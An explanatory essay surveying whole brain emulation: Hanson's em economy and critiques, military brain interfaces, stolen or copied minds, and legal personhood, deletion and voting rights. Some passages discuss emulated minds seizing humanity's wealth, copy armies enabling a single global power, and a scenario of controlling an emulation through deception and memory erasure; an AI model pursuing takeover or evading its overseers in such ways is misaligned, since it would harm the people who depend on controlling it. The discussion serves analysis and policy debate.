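Retirement might make the bargain kinder, but it may not be as cheap as Hanson and Karnofsky suppose. If costs were proportional to speed, a retiree whose mind cost $20 an hour at full speed could run a thousand times slower for about $175 a year. But in today's estimates, most of the chips are needed to store the synapses, however slowly the mind runs. Slowing down would save money only if operators kept retirees in cheap storage and let them take turns on the fast chips.

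Selection would favour people willing to work for low wages, even if most people were not. If one clan refused a wage that another accepted, only the second would keep growing. Lenders would look for capable people who would put up with hard lives, since they would be the most likely to repay. Copies inherit their source's values almost perfectly, so this selection could happen much faster than any change in human values through birth. Hanson expects the winners to be the clans that earned the best return over the long run, including on training and rest, rather than those that copied themselves most eagerly, which would run out of money. The happiness of such workers would be weak evidence that the arrangement was good for people in general, because the people who would hate it would not be among them.

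### Slaves, cogs and Hanson's replies

Caplan thinks Hanson's reasoning leads somewhere much darker. If employers can choose whom to copy, they will choose humble workaholics who never complain, and Caplan argues that most of these workers would effectively be slaves:

1. Most people, and so most legal systems, would not regard emulated people as human.
2. Living humans would decide whom to copy and under what conditions.
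3. Apart from morality and law, employers avoid slavery only because they cannot tell how much a worker is capable of.
4. Copying removes that uncertainty. An owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see how much they produced and punish any later copy that produced less.
5. The owners would have no reason to change, and workers bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan also doubts that emulated people would be conscious, and so would welcome this future.

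In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies that the first people scanned would be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. Since the scan would kill them, they would be unlikely to volunteer if they expected to become slaves. He adds that slaves have usually been a minority even where slavery was common, making up about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economist Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that parts of this history were wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860.

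The better reply is that slavery saves little when wages are close to the cost of running a worker. If an emulated worker costs $20 an hour to run and a free one will work for $21, enslaving the worker saves at most $1 an hour, and the owner has to pay for supervision out of that. Slavery would then be profitable only if fear made workers produce more. Hanson thinks fear would do this mainly in simple physical jobs, because complex work depends on initiative and attention. Caplan objects that most research on motivation is on workers who can quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly.

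One famous case cannot show how fear affects most skilled work, but Caplan is right that the usual evidence comes from free workers. If frightened workers produced even 10% more, their owners could undercut competitors, so the law would have to prevent the use of fear. Hanson asked Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan judged 80% of them wrong. Hanson counted the same objections and put the figure at 63%, attributing half of those errors to Caplan's belief that the workers would be like robots.

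The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander also worries that employers could adjust an emulated brain directly, for example by imitating a stimulant in a few regions without its effects on the heart. He fears they would remove sexual desire, then daydreaming, and finally take control of the worker's sense of reward, until nothing recognisably human was left. Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many of these traits make people productive. Breaks restore attention, a wandering mind notices problems that nobody assigned, and friendships help colleagues cooperate. Hanson's book cites research suggesting that mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by 1% a minute during rest, which implies spending about a tenth of the day on breaks.

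That reply is convincing for the first generation of workers, whose brains nobody would understand well enough to redesign. It is less convincing for later generations, because employers could test each change on thousands of identical copies, and competition would preserve only the profitable parts of human nature. Hanson gives no long-term assurance on this point.

Both critics also worried about living people. Caplan noted that, on Hanson's account, emulated people would live through thousands of years in a single human year. He estimated that if each of their generations had even a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the risk over that year would be about 40%. Hanson called it only "a reasonable hope" that shared laws and friendships would protect humans. After the two debated in October 2016, Hanson wrote that a 30% chance of human extermination within a year was meant as a maximum.

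### Karnofsky's digital people

Karnofsky accepts much of Hanson's economics but sees a better possible outcome. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* argues that people living in virtual worlds could be free of hunger and disease, and also of violence, since a virtual world need not transmit the sensation of a punch. They could also learn about themselves by experiment. Someone unsure about meditation could have a copy try it for several years before deciding whether to do the same. Researchers could compare copies who moved to another city with copies who stayed, which would give much clearer answers than comparing different people.

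Whoever controlled the virtual world could use it to torment the people inside, so Karnofsky thinks a good outcome depends on enforcing basic rights from the beginning.

Hanson also expects the poor to live in beautiful virtual surroundings without pain or hunger. He and Karnofsky differ mainly in emphasis. Karnofsky writes that digital people could be free from material need except for the computing resources that run them, but that exception is why wages are low in Hanson's scenario. A person in a virtual palace who must work 12 hours a day to stay switched on is still poor. The better outcome therefore requires protection from competition, such as limits on copying, a guaranteed minimum of computing time or ownership of enough capital to pay for computing.

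### When AI is the cheaper copy

Hanson thought human-level AI was two to four centuries away, because experienced researchers had said that their fields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years. Alexander objected in 2016 that published surveys of AI researchers gave less than 50 years. Bayesian Investor's blog review *The Age of Em* (2016) also listed the assumption that human-level intelligence would be hard to understand among the most uncertain. The doubters were right that AI would come before emulation.

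The wage argument still holds for AI, because it does not depend on the copied worker having once been human. If a machine can do a task for a given price, people cannot charge much more for the same result. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, about a millionth of what several hours of an emulated person's work would cost. Cheaper chips would not close the gap, because they would lower both costs. After the eleven halvings needed to bring an emulated person down to $20 an hour, the AI's memo would cost a few thousandths of a cent.

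The income from emulated workers and AI models goes to different people. An emulated worker earns at least enough to stay running, and might save, while the income from an AI model goes to whoever owns the model and the chips. Developers train AI models to do the work, so they don't need anyone to accept a destructive scan or a short life. Caplan's docile workers are much more like the AI systems that companies now sell than like a copied lawyer.

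Human wages would fall as far as they do in Hanson's scenario only if AI could do nearly everything. While AI lacks judgment, people who supply it may earn more, because each can oversee more work. A lawyer who checks AI-drafted contracts can serve more clients than one who writes them all. This advantage shrinks as AI learns to do the checking. Hanson noted in 1994 that people should prepare for AI as they would for uploads, by owning things other than their own labour.

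Emulated people would have to find work that needs a particular human. According to the memo, their value would have to come from that person's identity, values or way of reflecting. A company might pay $120,000 for three hours with the late designer of a failing dam if the designer remembered something undocumented and someone had already paid for the scan. A novelist's readers might want her to finish her own last book. A family might want a dead parent's advice on a decision that only the parent understood.

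Living people can do most of the work that calls for a human, and for far less than $40,000 an hour. Patients who want a human nurse, or defendants who want a human judge, don't need an emulated one. An emulation has an advantage only when the person is dead or needed in several places at once. Copying would also make some of this work less valuable, since fans would probably pay less to meet a singer if a thousand of her were available. Persona models are another cheap alternative, and a reader might accept one in place of the novelist. They would be much less useful to the dam's owners, because they could only guess at what the designer never wrote down.

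## Military use and security

Armed forces already fund research on connecting living soldiers to machines. Emulated soldiers exist only in forecasts, and arguments about them depend on the assumption that copying people has become cheap.

### What military planners expected from brain interfaces

In 2018 the US Defense Department asked a study group to predict how machines joined to the human body would change war over the next 30 years. In its report, *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), the group judged four technologies feasible by 2050: enhanced sight, enhanced hearing, a bodysuit that controls the muscles with light, and a two-way link between the brain and computers. The group thought only the brain link would be revolutionary, because soldiers could use it to command drones directly and communicate from brain to brain.

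The group recommended war games, talks with NATO allies and an effort to reverse "negative cultural narratives" about enhancement. None of this is official policy. The group chose not to examine how engineers would build the devices, so its dates are weak evidence of when they will be available. It expected civilian medicine to drive the technology more than defence would, which looks right so far, since the people with Neuralink's implant are patients in medical trials.

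Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe a war game that RAND, an American research organisation, held in July 2018. Technical and military experts played through two urban battles with an imaginary "toolbox" of working interfaces. They thought it would speed up communication and let one person control several machines. Brain-to-brain communication seemed the most useful and the riskiest. An enemy might steal information through the device or use it to influence the soldier, and infantry seemed especially likely to distrust it. The researchers advised starting with medical uses and devices that need no surgery.

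The players were told to assume that the devices worked, so the game shows what commanders might want from an interface, but not whether anyone can build it. At 1 bit per character, a soldier talking into a radio at 150 words a minute conveys about 15 bits a second, more than the best implants now manage. An interface could still help a pilot whose hands and voice are busy, but that is a much smaller benefit than dispelling the "fog" of war, which Emanuel and colleagues hoped interfaces would do.

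*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), by British and German defence planners, also covers drugs and genetics. The planners wanted armed forces to think of a person as a platform, much like a ship or an aircraft.

### What the programmes have produced

In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, which aimed to give able-bodied troops wearable devices that could read and write brain signals without surgery. The agency hoped soldiers would use the devices to control swarms of drones and defend computer networks. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names the six teams the agency chose for the programme.

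The skull muffles the brain's electrical signals, so a headset picks up much less than an implant. A team led by Battelle, an Ohio research organisation, planned to get around this with tiny particles that convert magnetic signals into electrical ones and back. Doctors would inject the particles and use a magnet to guide them to the right part of the brain. According to Battelle (2020), the first phase of the project had demonstrated the basic physics, and the second would improve the writing of signals to the brain. Battelle would prepare for human trials only if DARPA selected it for a third phase.

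Battelle's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface* (2021) reports that DARPA had recently funded six organisations for the second phase. Neither DARPA nor Battelle appears to have announced a human trial of the particles since.

More recent American equipment is much simpler and far from fully integrating soldiers with machines. INSS's *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, published by the US National Defense University, describes WARP, a system that combines body sensors with drug delivery. WARP could call for medical help when a soldier is hurt, and a later version might supply drugs that improve performance.

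Less is public about China's programmes. Binnendijk and colleagues report that Chinese factories, public transport, state-owned companies and the military use devices that monitor people's brain activity for signs of poor performance or sudden emotion. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry", but it did not describe any working weapon.

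Any of these devices would give an enemy something new to attack. The US Government Accountability Office warns that hackers could expose a user's brain data or interfere with the device. In *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, Carter (2026) argues that regulators have missed this danger because existing rules cover computer security, medical safety and data protection, and none deals with an enemy who tampers with brain signals.

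### Why rivals might strike first

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked whether predictable features of emulation could lead to catastrophe. One is that it could suddenly change the balance of power. A country that copied its best engineers, analysts and officers might overtake its rivals within months, and the rivals might prefer to attack before that happened.

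Suppose two countries are equally strong, but only one has emulated workers. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war over some prize, and each would lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting. For the country without emulation, attacking now is therefore worth 30% of the prize. If its rival's emulated workforce will cut its chance of winning to 10% within a year, it can expect only about 10% of the prize from a later settlement, so it does better to attack. The rival could promise to be generous, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. If the same shift took decades, the rival could make up for each year's small loss with immediate concessions instead of promises.

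Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, partly because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. All of today's AI chips together could run only about 800 emulated people, which would hardly upset the balance of power. If emulation arrived after chips had become 1,000 times cheaper, the same spending would buy enough to run 800,000. But an early arrival would leave governments less time to agree on how to handle it.

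They also suggest, less confidently, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulated people would then be larger. A larger and more varied population would presumably make it harder for copies of a few people to dominate.

Decisions might also come too fast for living leaders. Shulman (2009) raises this worry about all human-level software, including emulations, in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. The worry is weaker for emulations if they can run at only about five times human speed. A ten-day crisis would then feel like 50 days to an emulated adviser, which is an advantage but still leaves living leaders time to negotiate.

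AI will probably change the balance of power before emulation does, and the temptation to strike first is the same whether the new workers are emulated people or AI systems. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before general AI or in the race to build it.

### Stolen people

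A thief could copy an emulated person's file without that person noticing, whereas someone usually notices a kidnapping. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that most emulated people would fear this "mind theft", since a thief could enslave or torture the copy, learn its secrets or sell its skills.

An intelligence service with a stolen copy of an enemy general could question it and, if it refused to talk, restart it from the same saved moment and try a different story. The copy would not know how many times it had already been questioned. The service could also fight simulated battles against the copy to learn how the general would react. Backups protect a person from deletion, but they would not prevent theft, because each backup is another file that could be stolen.

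The size of the file would offer some protection against theft. A detailed emulation might take up 4 petabytes, which would take about 37 days to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, so guards might notice the traffic. A faster connection would shorten this, and an insider could carry the data out on about 130 large disks. Running the copy at full speed would then require tens of thousands of today's chips, which almost no one except governments and the largest companies would have. These obstacles would shrink as hardware improved.

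Attackers might also want the computers themselves. Someone who seized an enemy's data centre over the internet could delete the people running there and replace them with copies loyal to the attacker. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think the danger depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise world politics if computing power is easy to steal.

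Whether they would publish the technology also depends on whether engineers can secure the computers that run emulations. Openness looks safer if they can and more dangerous if they cannot. In 2014 they tentatively favoured the view that openness is safer, and recommended open research and free software. AI can now find software flaws for both attackers and defenders, so this recommendation should be reassessed before anyone relies on it.

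### Armies copied from one person

Armies need soldiers to risk their lives for others, which most people find hard. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that groups of emulated copies could do this much more easily. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, as worker ants do for their colony.

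Copies could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might share Parfit's view of survival and not mind deletion. Others might think deletion was death but accept it for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her work. Copies would also have a reason to encourage this attitude, because a woman who cares equally about two future copies of herself will want them to care about each other.

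Shulman's evidence that people might feel this way is weak. It includes the survey of philosophers about the teletransporter, but that question was about a person's successor, whereas a soldier facing deletion would have to identify with copies running at the same time as her. Still, a superorganism needs only one suitable volunteer. Its managers could test thousands of copies in staged situations, inspect the software and keep the version that seemed most reliably loyal.

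Using copies of one uploaded commander throughout a military would change the risk of a coup. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each with a 50% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is about one in 1,000. If they are copies who hear the same appeal in the same state of mind, they will nearly all decide alike, so the chance is close to 50%. Testing could lower that chance, but every commander would share any disloyalty the tests missed.

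A ruler could also choose a commander loyal to the ruler rather than to the constitution. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An army copied from someone who would have stormed it could not be relied on to refuse. Shulman imagines as many as one identical police officer for each ordinary resident. Such a force could protect a liberal democracy or keep a totalitarian government in power permanently.

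The same technique might make treaties easier to enforce. Two hostile countries could run a joint inspection team, made up of copies loyal to each side, inside a secure program that both had examined. The team could look anywhere in either country but send out only short, public messages, and any inspector could report a violation. Afterwards, the operators would return the inspectors to their earlier saved states, so neither country would learn the other's secrets. This works only if the computers are secure, and Eckersley and Sandberg were unsure whether they would be.

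Hanson replied to Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, where he treated Shulman's argument as support for the view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. Shulman made the more conditional claim that superorganisms would make a single global power easier to create, which would be disastrous if its values were bad but might prevent ruinous competition if they were good.

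### Whether such an army could be deterred

Nuclear deterrence relies on each side fearing retaliation. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to the response. Ordinary people would see this as a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism of emulated copies might see it as a temporary shortage of copies, which it could make up by building new computers with captured resources.

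An enemy could still deter a superorganism by threatening its shared aims, although threats to its individual members would work less well. Retaliation would destroy the computers, power stations and chip factories needed to replace lost copies, as well as the copies themselves. If an enemy hit the places where the superorganism stored its saved minds, it might lose them for good. Any living citizens would also be irreplaceable. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* makes the related point that if emulated people crowded into a few huge cities, as Hanson forecasts, a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them.

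### Copies that drift apart

This depends on the copies staying alike. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects the closest agreement between copies who shared all their experiences until recently, because each can predict what the other will do by asking what she would do. He contrasts them with human twins, who often differ considerably by their mid-twenties.

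If one emulated copy of a colonel spent a year defending a besieged city while another negotiated with the enemy, and both ran at five times human speed, each would live through five years that the other knew only from reports. The two might no longer agree about what the war is for, and each might refuse to die for the other's plan.

Shulman proposes keeping copies loyal by deleting them after a short time and starting again from the same saved state, but this also erases what they have learned. A colonel reset every month would know the current enemy only from briefings. The army could instead make new copies from the most successful colonel, but her values might have changed along with her skills, so it would have to test her loyalty again. Resets suit inspectors or guards better than commanders, who have to learn from the war they are fighting.

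An army of copies that stay identical is also easier to manipulate all at once than an army of different people. An enemy who stole one copy could try thousands of lies, threats and bribes on it, find one that worked, and use it against the whole army.

### Whether an emulated officer would count as human control

After 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules for weapons that choose their own targets, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

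Earlier that month, President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reports that no written statement after the talks included this.

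The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and defines an operator as a person who operates a weapon or platform. It does not address emulated people. If a navy had an emulated officer approve every missile launch, the directive's wording would leave open whether she counted as a person, which would give the missiles a human operator, or as software, which would make them autonomous weapons.

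The reasons for requiring human control of weapons might help to settle whether an emulation could provide it. One reason is human judgment. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm because a real attack would have involved many more. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. An accurate emulation of Petrov might well have made the same guess. But its accuracy would matter most under extreme stress, one of the hardest states for modellers to test.

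A human officer can refuse an illegal order, but copying emulated officers could weaken this safeguard. Suppose an emulated officer would refuse such an order 95% of the time and approve it the other 5% because of small differences in wording or timing. A commander who gave the order to 100 fresh copies would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one approval, and could delete the copies that refused. Courts would also struggle to hold anyone responsible if the copy that approved the order no longer existed.

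An emulated officer could have entirely human judgment and still not provide the protection that human control is meant to give, because others might be able to copy, reset or edit the officer to get a different answer. A rule could accept emulated officers only if nobody could do this, or it could require a living human. Drafters have little reason to choose yet, because nobody can build such an officer.

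Brain interfaces could raise a similar problem much sooner, because a decoder only estimates what its user intends. If a soldier's decoder sent a command that the soldier had only considered, a living human would have been involved, but it would be hard to say that a human had decided to fire.

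## Rights, law and political power

Courts, tax offices and election officials would have to decide whether an emulation counts as a person. In law, a person is anyone or anything that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Companies are legal persons although few people think they are conscious, so lawmakers could give emulations the same status without deciding whether they are conscious. Lawmakers could also deny that status to emulations that are conscious.

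### Laws against AI personhood

No country appears to have written a law for emulated people, but some American laws about AI might cover them by accident. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious or make related rules, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another such bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2.

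Suppose that Ruth, the source person in the test cases above, dies in Idaho and a company there runs an emulation of her. Idaho law, as reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, bars granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It does not define artificial intelligence. The emulation's lawyer could argue that the term means systems designed by engineers, not copies of human minds. Opponents could answer that the emulation is a program that thinks, or at least that the computer it runs on is an inanimate object. The lawyer might then claim, based on the word "granted", that the emulation is only keeping the personhood Ruth was born with. This claim would be hard to defend because the state would already have issued Ruth's death certificate.

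Tennessee's law excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Its effect on Ruth would also depend on whether an emulation is AI. An Ohio bill would cover emulations more clearly, because it defines AI as software, machines or systems that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. The bill would stop AI from acting as a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

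Lawmakers' reasons for these bills concern AI systems. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, said that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also mentioned people who try to marry AI companions. Neither point fits Ruth, who was a wife and mother before anyone scanned her. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that the states with these laws have also declared embryos to be people, which some defend because embryos could become people. Ruth could instead argue that she was a person before the scan.

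### Suffering in the first emulations

The worst harm might happen before anyone builds an emulation capable of bringing a legal claim. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) starts with animals because researchers will probably emulate them first. Nobody can prove whether an emulated mouse suffers, so Sandberg's principle is to assume the most and treat an emulation as if it could have every mental property of the original. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as wrong as pinching a real one's. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that researchers should give the mouse virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system.

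The argument for the principle is that protecting emulated mice wastes some effort if they feel nothing, but ignoring their pain if they do feel it could cause suffering on a huge scale, because researchers can repeat an experiment with a single command. Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. On that view, running a painful test 1,000 times on one saved mouse emulation is as bad as running it once on each of 1,000 mice.

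The principle requires almost no extra care for emulated flies, since people give real flies so little protection. For mice, it removes much of the appeal of virtual laboratory animals unless the painkillers work. The painkillers will work only if the modellers know which activity is painful, and a faulty emulation might enter states that no real mouse does. Researchers who study pain could not use painkillers at all. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg also pointed out in a 2013 talk that making virtual animals accurate would probably require tests on real ones.

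Flawed scans could leave early human emulations brain-damaged, and Sandberg thinks researchers would have a duty to look after them. Some might be unable to say what they wanted. Technicians could pause a damaged emulation and store it until they knew how to repair it, which seems better than deletion because it can be reversed. But the easiest repair would be to build a better model from the original scan. That would give the person's family a healthier emulation but leave the damaged one in storage.

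A working human emulation could still suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. To make her safe and useful, the company erases her memories, deceives her about whether she has escaped, punishes unwanted thoughts with fear and deletes many of her copies. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs, including confinement, unpaid work and the lack of a vote. They discuss advanced AI systems separately, and chose an emulation as their main example partly because nobody yet has a financial reason to dismiss its interests.

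Bradley and Saad argue that the company could not make up for the harm with pleasure, because a happy life for a later copy does nothing for the copies already deleted. Nor could Emma's consent justify the process, because that process would have shaped her until she gave it. These arguments are strong, but the scale of the story is doubtful. Emma lives through about 10 million years in one two-year stage of testing. At five times human speed, this would take a million copies running at once, each on tens of thousands of today's chips. A real company would have to test far less and might harm far fewer copies.

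In December 2025 the Carboncopies Foundation was still developing an ethics framework for whole-brain emulation. It is trying to write rules before the technology exists, having seen people consider the ethics of AI only after companies had released it. According to its *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the framework will cover researchers' long-term responsibilities, patients' informed consent, fair access and the wider effects on society.

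### Whether deleting a copy is killing

Suppose Ruth, an emulated person, copies herself on Monday, the copy spends the week doing her accounts, and Ruth deletes it on Friday. Whether she has killed someone or lost a week of memories depends on which theory of identity is right.

Sandberg says that death is bad for several connected reasons, and that emulation can separate them. An emulated climber who fell to her death could restart from last night's backup and lose only a day, which Sandberg calls a partial death. By the same reasoning, a law could punish deletion more severely the longer a copy had lived since the split. A copy would then have some protection after a week and full protection after, say, a year. Any such cut-off would be arbitrary, but the law already uses arbitrary cut-offs, such as the voting age.

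The law would also have to decide whose consent counts. If Ruth agrees on Monday that a copy of her will be deleted on Friday, the copy's answer on Friday should matter more, because she is the one who faces deletion. Even the copy's consent may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members would all agree to their treatment.

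Lawmakers could require people to store copies instead of deleting them. Ruth's copy differs from her by only one week's changes, so the archive would need to keep only those changes. That might be cheap, but a stored copy cannot act or feel unless somebody pays to run her. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that minds who die young when they could have lived very long lives have an especially strong claim to more life. If courts accepted that claim, the short-lived workers in Hanson's economy would no longer be cheap.

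### Who owns a scan

Until someone runs it, a scan is a file, and the company that paid to make it might claim to own it. In 1990 California's Supreme Court ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells his doctors had turned into a valuable product, although he could sue them for hiding their plans. A scanning company could cite that case against the family of the person scanned. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might sell the file. After the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought the business, including the genetic data of about 15 million customers, for $305 million.

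A buyer who ran a scan of a person's brain would own a computer with a person inside it. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating digital minds can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, so ordinary copyright law would protect them poorly. Lawmakers could ban the sale of human brain scans, and ban running one without permission that the source person gave while alive. They would have to pass the ban before the first sale, because a buyer could move the file abroad.

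Privacy laws give little protection to scans of preserved brains. In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to protect neural data, and California followed later that year. California's law covers information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. It would protect recordings from an implant, but a scan of a preserved brain measures structure after activity has stopped. The European Union's main data-protection law does not cover the dead. An American commission that drafts model state laws has been considering whether states need uniform rules on neural data, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) and Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2025).

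In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use by children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. The recommendation is not binding and, like Chile's amendment, is meant to protect living people from devices, so it would be a weak basis for a claim by an emulation.

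Once Ruth was running, whoever controlled her computer could also control her. Sandberg proposes that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. At about $25,000 each, 50,000 H100 chips would cost more than $1 billion. Until computers become far cheaper, almost every emulated person would run on hardware that someone else owns.

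In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) doubts that legal protection would be enough, because the officials who enforce it may be selfish or ignorant too. He suggests letting emulated people pay competing protection agencies or choose their citizenship, so that agencies or countries that treated them badly would lose customers or taxes. This might work for a well-paid engineer, but it would do little for workers who earned barely enough to stay switched on, or for anyone whose owner refused to let them move. Moving would also require transferring petabytes of data and finding thousands of available chips. Some public enforcement would therefore be necessary, even if imperfect.

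### Property, marriage, debts and crimes

Suppose Ruth owned a house, had a husband, owed $100,000 and had a fraud conviction. The table shows what would happen to each if the law treated her emulation as a new person or as Ruth.

| Ruth's affairs | Emulation is a new person | Emulation is Ruth | Problem if several copies run |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Her heirs get it | She keeps it | All the copies have the same claim |
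| Marriage | It ended when Ruth died | It continues | Her husband has several wives |
| Debts | Lenders collect from her estate | She owes them | Copies could divide the debt and default |
| Conviction | She has a clean record | She keeps the record | Every copy remembers the crime |

Present law would probably treat the uploaded Ruth as a new person at best, because a destructive scan leaves a dead body and a death certificate. Before the scan, Ruth could put her money in a trust, as some people who want their bodies frozen have done. The trustees could then pay for the upload's computer, but if the upload were not a legal person, she could not sue them for cheating her.

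Treating the emulation as Ruth would resemble how the law treats missing people who return after a court has declared them dead. Many legal systems let them recover whatever property remains, but leave a spouse's new marriage intact. A similar rule would return Ruth's unsold house and leave her husband's new marriage valid.

Copying a person raises harder legal questions. Sandberg asks whether a contract binds both copies if one of the parties has been copied, and whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property. Equal shares would work for a bank account but not for a debt. If a $100,000 debt were split equally among 100 copies and 90 went bankrupt, the lender would get back only $10,000. The law could instead make every copy liable for the whole debt until it was paid, which would also discourage people from copying themselves to escape their creditors.

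Guilt could depend on whether a crime was committed before or after the copying. Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that closely related copies might similarly share responsibility. Under this rule, if Ruth committed fraud on Monday and copied herself on Tuesday, both women would be guilty, but a fraud that one of them committed alone on Wednesday would be hers only. Prosecutors would want the other woman as a witness against her, since she would know the accused's habits, passwords and secrets. Her evidence about Monday would incriminate them both, so a court would have to decide whether she had a right to stay silent.

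### How many votes a thousand copies have

In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes. If each copy of a citizen could vote, 538 copies of one Gore voter would have reversed the result. Such fraud would be affordable even with expensive computers. At $40,000 an hour, running 538 copies for an hour each would cost about $21.5 million, far less than a presidential campaign spends. One cluster could run them one after another in a little over three weeks.

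Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 paper considers digital minds of all kinds, most of them AI systems, and includes whole-brain emulations as a special case. Its main concern is that software can reproduce far faster than people. Digital minds could become a huge majority and, under ordinary democratic rules, control taxes, welfare and property law. If a country paid each of its 100 million people a basic income of $12,000 a year, and emulated people then brought the population to a billion, the same budget would pay $1,200 each. If digital minds were cheaper to support, sharing the money according to how much life it could buy would hurt biological people even more.

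Supporting one emulated person would currently cost an estimated $350 million a year, as much as a basic income for 29,000 living people. The danger to the welfare budget depends on this cost falling enormously, but the danger to elections does not.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could copy themselves, and then applying the same rules to digital minds. They offer three examples:

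- **Bonds:** anyone who makes a new mind must first set aside enough money to support it. This protects the welfare budget, but it means that the rich can have more copies than the poor.
- **Quotas:** the government issues a limited number of permits to reproduce. This limits both votes and welfare claims, but officials would have to inspect private computers to find illegal copies.
- **Shared votes:** a person who makes copies must divide their vote among them. This removes the incentive to copy for political gain, but a copy who had lived independently for 20 years might still have only a thousandth of a vote.

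To make it harder to win elections by creating copies, the law could have copies share one vote at first and give each a full vote after many years of separate life. A patient politician could still plan ahead, so the waiting period would need to be long, and a quota might also be necessary. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman add that the law might limit the political power of illegal copies even if they had the same moral status as everyone else, though this would punish the copies for something their maker did.

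The simplest alternative would be to give votes only to living humans. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this, because people have often used similar arguments to oppress others. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. An AI system might differ enough from humans to justify different treatment, but they say emulations are too similar to us for that argument to apply.

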